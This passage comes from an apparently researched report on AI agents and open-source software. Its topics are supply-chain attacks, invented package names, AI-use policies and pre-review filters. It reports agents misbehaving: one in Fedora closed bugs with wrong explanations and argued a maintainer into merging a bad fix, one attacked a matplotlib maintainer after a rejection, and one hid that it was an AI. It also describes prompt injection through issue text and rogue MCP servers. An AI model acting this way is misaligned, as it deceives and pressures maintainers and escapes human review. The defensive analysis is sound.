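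The result depends on how many repairs work. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 70% of the fixes brought some improvement, and a third introduced a new fault within the function's intended use. If the agents' repairs did no better than that, the project would end the month with only about 10 fewer defects, compared with 18 fewer before it used agents. But if people's repairs failed just as often, the reduction before agents would have been only about 6, and the project would do better with agents. Nobody has measured how often people's repairs fail in this way, so we don't know whether the project would do better with or without agents.

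Other evidence favors the agents. They changed tests in 37% of their performance fixes, compared with 15% in an older study of human fixes, though the two studies covered different projects. Only 11% of the agents' fixes included a test or benchmark of speed. Agents have also found serious flaws that people had missed, including curl's worst in years. The case for agents should get stronger as models improve, because better models introduce fewer defects and more of their repairs work.

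It applies best when a maintainer runs the agent on a known problem and can check the result, for example with a test that reproduces the reported bug. It is weaker for new features, which add code to maintain and often repair nothing. Agents also do much of this feature work. A component with no active maintainer gains nothing from a fix that nobody has the right to merge.

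## How a bad change spreads through the supply chain

A mistake in merged code stays inside the project until someone publishes a release containing it. After that, the damage depends on how quickly downstream users install the release and how soon someone notices the problem. Malware that an attacker adds to a release spreads the same way.

### From one release to many users

A program's direct dependencies are the packages its developers chose. Those packages have their own dependencies, which the developers may never have heard of. For example, many projects had the word-wrap flaw only because they used ESLint, which uses optionator, a package that depended on word-wrap.

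A dependency list usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each package. On a fresh installation, the package manager (the program that downloads packages) installs the newest version in each range, including for indirect dependencies. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions from an earlier installation. Projects that have no lock file, or that use a bot to update it, can install a new release within minutes of its publication, before anyone has looked at it.

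Suppose that each day a share *u* of the users still on the old version move to the new one, and that *D* days pass before someone discovers the problem and withdraws the release. The share on the old version shrinks exponentially to e^(−uD), and everyone else has installed the bad release:

```
share exposed = 1 − e^(−uD)
```

If users who haven't yet updated do so at a steady rate of 10% per day, a problem found after 3 days has reached 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, of users. It reaches half of them after about a week and 95% after 30 days.

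In real incidents, *D* has ranged from minutes to weeks. Researchers spotted a malicious release of a development kit from Tensorlake, a cloud company, about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives roughly 20 minutes for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, quarantined a bad version of Microsoft's Agent Framework after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). The hosting company OVHcloud took 94 minutes to block altered copies of its command-line tool, based on the times in Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). The backdoored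 version of xz came out on 23 February 2024, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), and nobody found the backdoor until 28 March.

| Release | Time until discovery or removal | Share exposed if *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | 11 minutes | 0.08% |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 minutes | 0.14% |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes | 0.2% |
| OVHcloud, October 2026 | 94 minutes | 0.7% |
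| xz, February 2024 | 34 days | 97% |

The last column is only an illustration, because real users don't all update at the same rate. Most people get xz through a Linux distribution, which packages thousands of components into an operating system and may take months to adopt a new version. The xz attacker seems to have been aiming for a Red Hat release due at the end of April, so the true share was far below 97%. The formula also fits OVHcloud badly, because the attacker there replaced the files of five existing releases. Even users who asked for an older version could get the malware.

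TechRadar estimated that the first bad version of Agent Framework was downloaded about 150 times in the 31 minutes it was available, based on a usual rate of 287 downloads an hour. The attacker uploaded another bad version, which was available for about 8 minutes and brings the estimate to about 187. Some of those downloads will have been automated copies that nobody ran.

An indirect dependency can slow the spread of a bad release. Suppose a package in the middle accepts only one exact version of the faulty component, so its maintainers must publish an update before their users receive the fault. If maintainers publish and users install updates at the same rate *u*, the share exposed after D days is 1 − (1 + uD)e^(−uD). With *u* = 0.1, that gives 4% after 3 days, compared with 26% for a direct dependency, but 80% after 30 days. The repair is also delayed because it has to pass through the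 same package.

Even without a middle package, it takes 23 days at this rate for nine in ten affected users to install a fix. Installing the fix ends the problem for an ordinary bug, but it does not protect passwords that the malware has already sent to an attacker.

Malware in a popular package may be found sooner than an ordinary bug because several security companies scan new releases for code that steals credentials. Those scans aren't designed to catch a function that returns the wrong answer for unusual input. Detection can also depend on luck. TanStack acknowledged that its compromise could have gone unnoticed far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

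### Small changes that carry the most risk

A thousand new lines in a rarely used feature can do less damage than one line in a file that determines what other code runs. Four kinds of change deserve the most suspicion for their size:

| What changes | Why a few lines matter |
|---|---|
| Dependency lists and lock files | They bring in other people's code, which the reviewer doesn't see in the pull request |
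| Build and installation scripts | They run on developers' machines before anyone uses the package |
| CI settings | They determine whose code runs with the project's own permissions |
| Anything that handles release credentials | Whoever holds these can publish without passing review |

Tensorlake's product runs AI-generated code in isolated environments, but when a developer installed its kit, an installation script ran the malware on the developer's own machine, outside that isolation. The Agent Framework malware ran every time Python started, even if no program used the framework, and the framework kept working as usual, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026).

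On 10 May an outsider opened a harmless-looking pull request to TanStack, and the project's CI settings let the pull request's code run with more rights than a stranger's code should have. That code left a tainted file in storage that the release process later reused. The next day, after maintainers had merged unrelated work, the release process published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The release process already had permission to publish to npm, so the attacker could do this without stealing a password. People outside the project reported the attack, and TanStack worked with npm to remove the malicious package files. TanStack has since removed the unsafe settings and restricted who and what can publish.

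An attacker bypassed OVHcloud's tests and build process, which were working as intended, by uploading files directly to a tool's GitHub release page. The attacker used a contributor's GitHub account that had been under somebody else's control for about seven months. OVHcloud had not turned on GitHub's option to prevent changes to published releases. A customer noticed the problem. Users who built the tool from source were safe because the attacker never changed the source code.

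Removing a bad release doesn't end an attack if the attacker still has working credentials. The second malicious version of Agent Framework appeared two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first.

### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has ever published. Trying to install one usually fails, but an attacker may register the invented name and put malware there. Neither npm nor PyPI reviews first-time uploads, so the next person who follows the same advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

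Spracklen and colleagues ran the best-known test of how often models name packages that don't exist, generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April with the same prompts and five newer models, producing 199,840 samples. He checked each name against the live registries in November.

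| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Samples with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level, but the best result has not improved on the 3.59% that the best model reached in 2024. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mainly because some correct code was counted as wrong. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.

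All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products, although the registries block some of the names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from a real package, which makes them easy to miss in a dependency list.

Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Of 2,282 names that models invented, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 is known to have carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and some may belong to researchers keeping the names from attackers. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented ones, roughly one in every 1,800 to 2,500 package mentions would lead to a package that a stranger had recently created under an invented name. The models also suggested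 at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

His list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, so he could compare the published names with similar unpublished ones. None of the 87 published names gained an owner, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that the comparison could only have detected a rise to about 10% or more.

The models in this test answered from memory and are not the newest. Current agents probably make this mistake less often, since an agent that looks a name up in the registry before using it will avoid most invented packages. A lookup doesn't help once somebody has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality placeholders. Such a package installs successfully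 and the tests may pass, so a reviewer should check who publishes a new dependency as well as whether it exists.

### xz: trust earned over years, then abused

xz is a set of compression tools with a small library that many Linux programs use. Lasse Collin had looked after it since 2009, largely alone. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the attack on it from 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages.

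Somebody using the name Jia Tan first wrote to the mailing list on 29 October 2021 and began sending useful patches. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how an account named Jigar Kumar complained in April 2022 about how slowly Collin published releases, and how later messages put more pressure on him. Przymus and Durieux think that several such accounts were sock puppets. By December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes without Collin. In 2023, Jia Tan did most of the maintenance, including translations, CI and the build system, and moved the project to GitHub.

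The attack came in version 5.6.0. The attacker had disguised the harmful code as a test file, which is unremarkable in a compression project, and a small change to the build script activated it. That change was missing from the project's Git history, so anyone reviewing commits would not have seen it. It appeared only in the package that Jia Tan prepared for the release, where some differences from Git are normal.

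The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but some Linux distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd's library uses xz. This indirect dependency could have let the attacker log in to affected servers without a valid password.

A Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database noticed that logins were using an unusual amount of processor time and traced the cause, which no test or review had caught. Distributions had not yet shipped the affected version to most servers, and the early discovery prevented widespread exploitation.

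Most of Jia Tan's ordinary contributions are still in xz, according to *Beneath the Mask*. A maintainer who judged Jia Tan by the quality of the work would have formed a favourable and mostly accurate opinion, because only the intention was bad. The project's one maintainer was tired and had nobody to share the work with except the attacker.

### Whether agents make such a reputation cheaper

Jia Tan took about 14 months to go from a first message to merging changes alone, and much of that time went into real work that an agent can now do. LWN's *The hidden vulnerabilities of open source (FastCode)* quotes an article arguing that volunteers have no realistic way to tell a helpful newcomer from a persona generated by a language model, or real complaints from an artificial pressure campaign. The fear is reasonable, but the article doesn't cite an actual case.

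The closest thing to a case of an AI agent using a credible record to attack open-source software is an account called Kai Gritun. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, which draws on research by the security company Socket, describes how the agent copied popular repositories in bulk and submitted technically correct fixes. It quickly built a record that would take a person months. Its GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI, which came out only when it emailed an engineer at Socket. The case shows that an agent can now build a credible record with little effort, but not that anyone has used one for an attack.

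Merged fixes also don't give a contributor the right to publish releases. Jia Tan got that right by relieving one person of work over a long period, and a maintainer takes time to become willing to hand over control, however fast the patches arrive. But waiting takes little effort for an attacker with agents. One person could keep many such personas going in different projects, whereas Jia Tan's work on xz must have taken up a good part of somebody's week.

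There is better evidence that agents help attackers try more often. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes malicious contributions to the open-source repositories of Datadog, a monitoring company. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week from staff and outsiders, and its screening caught the malicious contributions described. A foundational component with a single maintainer has no comparable screening.

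An episode in Fedora, a Linux distribution, suggests that agents can also wear maintainers down. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who tests Fedora, wrote to its mailing list about an agent using a long-standing contributor's account. The agent had closed bug reports with plausible but wrong explanations and reassigned dozens of others. It had also sent an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and answered objections with generated arguments that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

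Two of its changes had gone out in Anaconda 45.5 about a day before Williamson's message. The Anaconda team reverted them by 28 May and proposed withdrawing the build. One of the changes preserved a setting that seemed unrelated to the reported bug. Another developer pointed out that the setting matched the system's default, so the change probably had no practical effect.

The contributor said someone had stolen his credentials. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's activity back to at least 2016, long before such agents existed, and reports that Williamson had doubts about some of the later messages in the contributor's name. None of the activity Williamson had seen looked outright malicious, and the motive remains unknown. Fedora's policy makes people responsible for their AI-assisted contributions, but as It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's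 Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* points out, it could not apply to whoever was using a stolen account.

### Shai-Hulud: releases from accounts that people already trusted

An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials doesn't need to build a reputation. Shai-Hulud is a worm, meaning malware that copies itself, that spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm ran and looked for the developer's credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the worm then logged in to npm as that developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published them. Every new victim with publishing rights gave it more packages to infect.

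| Wave | Packages | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 500 | |
| November 2025 | 796 | Over 20 million downloads a week |
| 11 May 2026 (TanStack) | 42 | 84 versions in six minutes |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | 639 versions in one hour |
| ChainDrop, later in 2026 | 444 | 1,381 versions, over 2 billion downloads a month |

The November numbers come from Datadog, as cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and those for 19 May come from TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). ITPro's *Shai-Hulud* reports that ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of one maintainer of several very popular packages. The download numbers measure how popular the packages normally are, not how many people installed an infected version. The number of infected installs would be far lower if npm removed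 the infected version quickly.

Screening newcomers' pull requests would have caught none of the releases that the worm published with stolen credentials, because those releases never were pull requests and came from accounts with years of honest history. TanStack's attacker did open a pull request as a newcomer, but the attack worked without a maintainer accepting it.

Registry screening can also miss known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 npm's malware scan let through four releases containing a version of the worm that researchers had already documented. The group behind the worm had published the worm's source code on GitHub in May. GitHub quickly removed it, but copies probably survive, so other people may be behind later waves.

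To contain the attack, CISA advised developers to replace all their credentials, return to versions from before the attack and require phishing-resistant logins. After the xz backdoor, Fedora had discussed requiring a second login factor, but settled for recommending it to its most privileged packagers. Requiring a second factor makes a stolen password less useful, but it would not have stopped the TanStack releases, which the project's own automation published.

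### What the attacks are known to have cost

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has published one of the most detailed accounts of downstream harm, *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). It reports that the malware first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, one minute after the first bad TanStack release. A 20-minute *D* did not protect a company whose builds picked up new versions that quickly.

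Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. An attacker used it to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The copies included private code, internal notes and some business contacts' names and email addresses. The attacker did not reach customers' production systems or alter the code that the company delivers to users, and the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering.

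To recover, the company froze non-critical code changes for more than a week, scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 connected applications and carried out 2,300 pull-request reviews in one critical repository alone. OpenAI also confirmed that the campaign had affected it. On 19 May, thousands of GitHub repositories created with stolen credentials appeared.

Some of the worst possibilities have not been shown to happen on any scale. The November 2025 worm could destroy files in a user's home directory, but only if it failed both to spread and to send out what it had stolen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that nothing shows every infection triggered this. The paper also classes Shai-Hulud as conventional malware, which is not evidence for the more speculative fear that an infection could pass from one AI model to another through the text they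 read.

### The project's own agents and MCP servers

Maintainers who use agents also have to trust the agents' tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers about six months after the protocol's release. A general code scanner found security weaknesses in 7.2% of them. The most common, at 3.6%, was a password or key written into the code, where anyone could read it.

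The percentages are less solid than the size of the study suggests. Hasan and colleagues count 277 weaknesses in 42 servers, which is 2.2% of 1,899. The reported 7.2% would match a total of about 580, so it may be based on a smaller group. The researchers also ran a specialised scanner for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions that manipulate the model. It flagged four of the 73 servers they could scan (5.5%), so the true share could plausibly be about 2% to 13%.

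Older research found weaknesses in 46% of Python packages. MCP servers are not necessarily safer, because the studies used different tools and the typical server had under a thousand lines of code. The server data is also from June 2025, and developers have since rewritten or replaced many servers.

A well-written server can still be dangerous because of what the agent does with it. An agent that triages issues reads text from strangers, and the model cannot reliably tell a bug report from an instruction hidden in one. If the agent also holds a token that can merge code or publish a release, a stranger may be able to use those rights through it. The user's permission settings can limit this, but the usual GitHub token allows merging as well as reading.

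Malware has also exploited AI agents. In February 2026 Socket found 19 npm packages that imitated popular tools, including AI coding assistants. The packages stole credentials, spread themselves and added a rogue MCP server to the settings of assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). The server could feed the assistant hidden instructions to read private files and send them out. The wave of 19 May also planted code in developers' VS Code and Claude Code environments to survive a clean-up. A developer who removes an infected package therefore also has to check the agent's settings.

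An agent is dangerous when it reads text from strangers, holds valuable credentials and can act on other systems. A project can separate these abilities by giving the agent that reads issues no credentials and having a different agent prepare changes. This helps only if a person decides what to pass on, because the first agent's summary of an issue can carry a hidden instruction to the second.

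## Project rules on AI use, disclosure and responsibility

Maintainers can restrict the agents they run themselves, but for a stranger's agent they can only set conditions for the person who runs it. In the Linux Foundation survey that Help Net Security covered, about a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. The rest had no written policy or were still working on one. Most of the written policies require contributors to disclose AI use and check their own changes before submitting them.

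One in ten of the 234 respondents is at most about 23 people, and some of them may work on the same project. Still, more than half of the projects had no settled rule, and sampling error is unlikely to account for this.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What an outside contributor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Gentoo, a Linux distribution | Submit no AI-generated work |
| Permission with disclosure | Ghostty, a terminal program | Name the AI tool, describe how much it did, and work only on issues the maintainers have accepted |
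| A person answerable for every line | The Linux kernel | Review the code and sign it off personally |
| Limits for newcomers | webpack, a tool for packaging JavaScript | Begin with small changes that they fully understand |

Gentoo introduced its AI ban in April 2024. RedMonk gives the reasons as copyright, quality and ethics, in particular the environmental harm of training models. NetBSD, an operating system, is slightly less strict. Its developers must treat AI-generated code as "tainted" and need written approval from the core team before they add any. That rule still stood in October 2026, and System76 had banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to the Russian article *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). NetBSD had also raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000. Some donors may have given because of the ban, but nobody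 has shown that it increased donations.

At first, Ghostty only required contributors to disclose any AI assistance. The rule began in August 2025, and within weeks about half of the pull requests carried a disclosure, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, tightened the rule in January 2026. Writing as mitchellh (2026), he estimated that careless use of AI had multiplied bad contributions by ten or more. Outsiders may now use AI only for accepted issues, and he bans people who submit bad AI-generated content. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* also bars contributions from people who can't explain their changes without AI. The developers of Delve, a debugger, have adapted the policy for their project.

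web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* is milder. The project, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, only encourages disclosure, and only when AI contributed significantly to a commit. It is stricter about conversation. People must write their own issue descriptions, pull-request descriptions and replies, and must label any AI text and put it in a separate collapsible block. Repeated violations can lead to a ban.

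A Linux kernel patch needs a `Signed-off-by` line, with which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance, AI agents must not add that line. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

The same document also contains instructions for AI assistants, which only help if the assistants read them. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and list anything it couldn't check. It must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. A coding agent on GitHub would break an equivalent rule if its host let it call `create_pull_request` without a person's approval.

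webpack's maintainers address newcomers directly. They advise them to build confidence through small steps and feedback, and they object to people who pass a reviewer's comments to a language model. Some policies modelled on Ghostty's tell junior developers who want help with learning not to use AI at all. That comes close to banning AI from first contributions, but it is a condition for getting the maintainers' help.

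### The reasons behind them

Some projects worry that a model may reproduce somebody else's copyrighted code. LWN reported in 2025 that kernel developers feared a repeat of the SCO lawsuits, in which a software company claimed that Linux contained code it owned. The BSD projects have a further concern because their licences let anyone reuse the code with few conditions, while the GPL requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source. If model-generated code included GPL code, the BSD projects could no longer honestly offer the result on their own terms.

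A ban reduces this risk only as far as people obey it. A sign-off gives the project somebody to hold responsible, but that person usually can't tell whether the model copied anything.

The other worry is that nobody owns AI output. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that US courts won't enforce the GPL on Linux if nobody can tell which parts came from a model. The post relies on guidance from the US Copyright Office, which asks people to claim only the parts they wrote. Under that guidance, people keep copyright in their own contributions, and people wrote most of the kernel long before these tools existed. Unlabelled code could make a lawsuit harder, but the post's conclusion goes well beyond the guidance.

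Several foundations wrote their AI policies mainly to address such legal questions. The Linux Foundation allows AI-generated code if licensing requirements are met, and the Apache Software Foundation has recommended a "Generated-by:" line since 2023. RedMonk complains that these policies don't help maintainers who have too much to read. OpenInfra is a partial exception because it tells reviewers to treat AI-generated code as coming from an untrusted source.

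For projects that teach newcomers, the main loss from AI-generated patches is the conversation between reviewer and contributor. According to the Palisadoes contributor guide, review is meant to share knowledge as well as finish a task. Its reviewers will help a newcomer even when someone experienced could do the job faster, because they regard it as a long-term investment. They can't make that investment when a contributor submits an AI-generated patch without understanding it. Hashimoto likewise sees no need to put effort into teaching during a review if there is only an AI on the other side.

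The argument for allowing AI tools is that they work. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still leads it, directed Claude Code in writing a series of patches for reading cached files. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that eight threads reading one file went from about 10 million reads a second to about 30 million. He measured this on a laptop with some security protections off, and the workload was narrow. AI tools also helped him understand a bug in code he had found too obscure to follow. He then ran tests that confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013.

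Torvalds said it had taken about six months to set up his tool so that it stopped giving bad answers. He therefore wants to judge people by whether they understand what they submit, whatever they used to write it. Hashimoto holds nearly the same view, and many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day.

They disagree with the bans mostly about time. Maintainers have to read a patch to judge its quality, and they don't have time to do that. A rule about tools or accepted issues lets them refuse some patches unread. It will also exclude some good patches, which is a reasonable trade-off for an overloaded project but a poor one for a project with time to spare.

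### How Linux dropped its disclosure line

The kernel's first guidance on AI, from early 2026, also required a disclosure line in each AI-assisted patch. The example in the documentation named the tool, the model and two code-analysis programs:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

On 1 July Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", because the names gave companies free advertising and added little information. The next day, Layton proposed removing the line altogether, since many people left it out and nobody had explained what the data was for. The September version of the Linux kernel guidance includes Brauner's change.

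Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list. He said he wanted to know when somebody had used a language model, and that the disclosure line was already useful for many patches in his areas.

The maintainers nevertheless agreed to drop the line at their annual summit on 8 October. Kroah-Hartman supported the removal by then, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. The current guidance no longer mentions the line. It had appeared on 1,884 (10%) of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to the seventh release candidate. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models.

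The line was a poor detector of AI use. If AI helped with half of those patches and everybody who added the line was telling the truth, the line identified a fifth of the AI-assisted patches. A reviewer who saw no line could lower the estimated chance that AI had helped with a patch only from 50% to 44%. If AI helped with 90% of the patches, the estimate would fall only to 89%.

Some contributors had never read the rule. Others didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. Torvalds had pointed out in January that people who submit careless work have the least reason to label it. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors said they never mention AI use, and the true share may be higher, since people who hide it from maintainers may also hide it from a survey. In May 2025, curl added a checkbox to ask people who reported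 vulnerabilities whether they had used AI, but the bad reports kept coming.

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the summit that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Enforcing it would have been hard, because there is no reliable way to prove that somebody used AI.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. Summit participants suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but it won't become part of the permanent history. That will make it harder to find out later whether AI-written changes caused more kernel bugs, and counts of AI-assisted commits will be even more incomplete.

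### What disclosure is still good for

Disclosure can change how carefully somebody reads. In 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin submitted a patch for Linux 6.15 that a language model had written entirely, including its description, and he didn't disclose this. The patch worked but slowed the kernel down. Torvalds acknowledged that reviewers had not examined it properly, partly because it had no label, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports. The case is weak evidence that a label would have caught the problem, since reviewers overlook slowdowns in code by people too. (It was Levin who posted the patch removing the disclosure line in October.)

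Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued more generally that a policy is worth keeping because it tells people what a project expects, even if some contributors ignore it or cheat. He also feared that without one, submitters would argue whenever a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that such rules made no more sense than forbidding compilers. This doesn't quite answer Pinchart, who was asking for disclosure, and that doesn't require forbidding AI.

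When a project requires disclosure, a contributor who names the AI tool and describes what it did also accepts responsibility for the result. If a contributor conceals the tool, the maintainer can close the pull request for breaking the rule without first showing that the code is bad, which may take an hour's reading. Delve's *AI Usage Policy* even covers pull requests in which a maintainer only suspects undisclosed AI use.

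Suspicion of AI use is a dangerous standard, though, because someone who wrote a verbose patch by hand can't prove it, and newcomers or people writing in a second language may be the most likely to be suspected. Asking the contributor about the code is a fairer test. If they can explain it, who typed it matters much less, except for copyright.

At the kernel summit, Thomas Gleixner also half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` line as an alternative, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Contributors could fake such a line as easily as they could omit the old one, but it would at least be aimed at the people maintainers most want to teach.

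### Eleven remedies and who would adopt them

Projects have also tried or considered measures other than rules about AI use. For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, researchers interviewed 11 maintainers and drew 11 remedies from their answers. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each remedy in their own projects. The researchers assigned the effort ratings themselves, based on what the maintainers had described.

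| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for intent, a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
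| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age or size | Medium | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's plan before, or instead of, the code | High | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing triage, the first sorting of submissions, among more people | High | 34% |

Low-effort remedies average 69%, medium-effort ones 62% and high-effort ones 41%. In a random sample of this size, each figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But the drop for the four high-effort remedies is too large to be noise.

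The respondents weren't a random sample, because the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and by writing to people who work on the 294 popular projects in their study. The percentages also measure intentions, and a remedy may be popular because it is easy. Nobody has tested whether any of the remedies reduces the time maintainers spend or improves the code they accept.

### How cheap defences can close a project

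The researchers warn of what they call a rigidity trap, in which the easiest remedies save time by turning people away, including future maintainers. tldraw, a whiteboard program, went furthest and began closing all outside pull requests automatically in January 2026. Steve Ruiz, its founder, called the policy temporary until GitHub offered better controls. He had found it easier to write fixes with AI than to clean up other people's AI-written ones. Some of the worst submissions came from poor issues that his own AI scripts had written and that contributors had then given to their agents.

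Closing a project to outside changes would do damage that takes years to show. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, loses two a year and replaces them with people who first contributed three years earlier. If it stops accepting outside changes today, it will still have ten maintainers in three years, because their replacements are already contributing. In the second year, the only visible effect would be a shorter queue of changes to review. After the third year, nobody replaces the two who leave each year, so the project has no maintainers left eight years from now.

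This is a prediction, because the researchers have no data on projects that closed and then ran out of people, and their survey asked what respondents might do. The risk also depends on who pays for the work. A company can hire developers for its own product, so tldraw may lose little. A volunteer library with one maintainer can recruit only from outsiders, but its maintainer has the least time to read what they send. Torvalds told the summit that the time had come to make contributing to the kernel harder for newcomers. The kernel had nearly 800 first-time contributors in the 7.3 cycle alone, so it could lose many of them before it ran short of people.

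The researchers would rather have projects ask for small proofs of engagement, such as explaining why a change is needed, how the code works and which alternatives failed. A newcomer who has done the work can answer in a few minutes, whereas the questions would slow down someone submitting fifty changes a day. But agents can answer questions too. In Fedora, an agent's replies wore down a maintainer until he merged its fix. The researchers think understanding is harder to fake over a whole discussion than in a single pull request, though they ask how soon agents will learn to get past such questions.

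### Who answers for an agent

All these rules assume that a person is responsible for each submission. In 2026 an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent published an attack on him. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) describes the incident as something that had previously seemed too far-fetched to expect.

A project's usual penalties, such as closing a pull request or banning an account, are of little use against people who run AI agents. They matter to contributors who want the project's good opinion, but someone running an agent can open another account, and the maintainers may never learn who that person is.

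The person running the agent is the obvious one to answer for it, because they chose its task, gave it an account and could have switched it off. They may well not have told it to attack anyone, but they let it publish unsupervised and can fairly answer for that decision. The company that supplied the model has some responsibility for how the model behaves, though it can't supervise every account that uses it. Only the site that hosts the account can reliably suspend it, and the site may also be the only one able to trace the account's owner.

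Under the kernel's rules for assistants, only a person can sign off a patch, so code from an unattended agent can't get in unless somebody accepts responsibility for it. This would not stop an agent from publishing an article somewhere else. The rule that an assistant must never send anything itself would have stopped the article too, if the person running the agent had followed it.

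## Filters applied before a human reads the change

Rules about AI use work only on contributors who read and follow them. A project can also have software check every submission before a maintainer looks at it. Help Net Security reports that in the Linux Foundation survey, maintainers usually relied on knowing the contributor or reading the code themselves, and about a quarter had no check for AI-assisted code.

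The table lists the common filters in roughly the order in which a submission meets them.

| Filter | Input | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to submit | The account's rights in the project | Only collaborators may open pull requests |
| Cap | Pull requests the account already has open | No more than a set number at once |
| Issue or template | The description | It links an issue and fills in every heading |
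| Build and tests | The code | It builds, and the tests pass |
| Proof of testing | The description | It includes test output or a screenshot |
| Size and file limits | The list of changed files | Under a set number of lines, with no edits to CI settings |
| Account signals | The account's history | The account is old enough and hasn't copied dozens of projects today |
| Endorsement | A list of known people | A trusted contributor has vouched for the sender |

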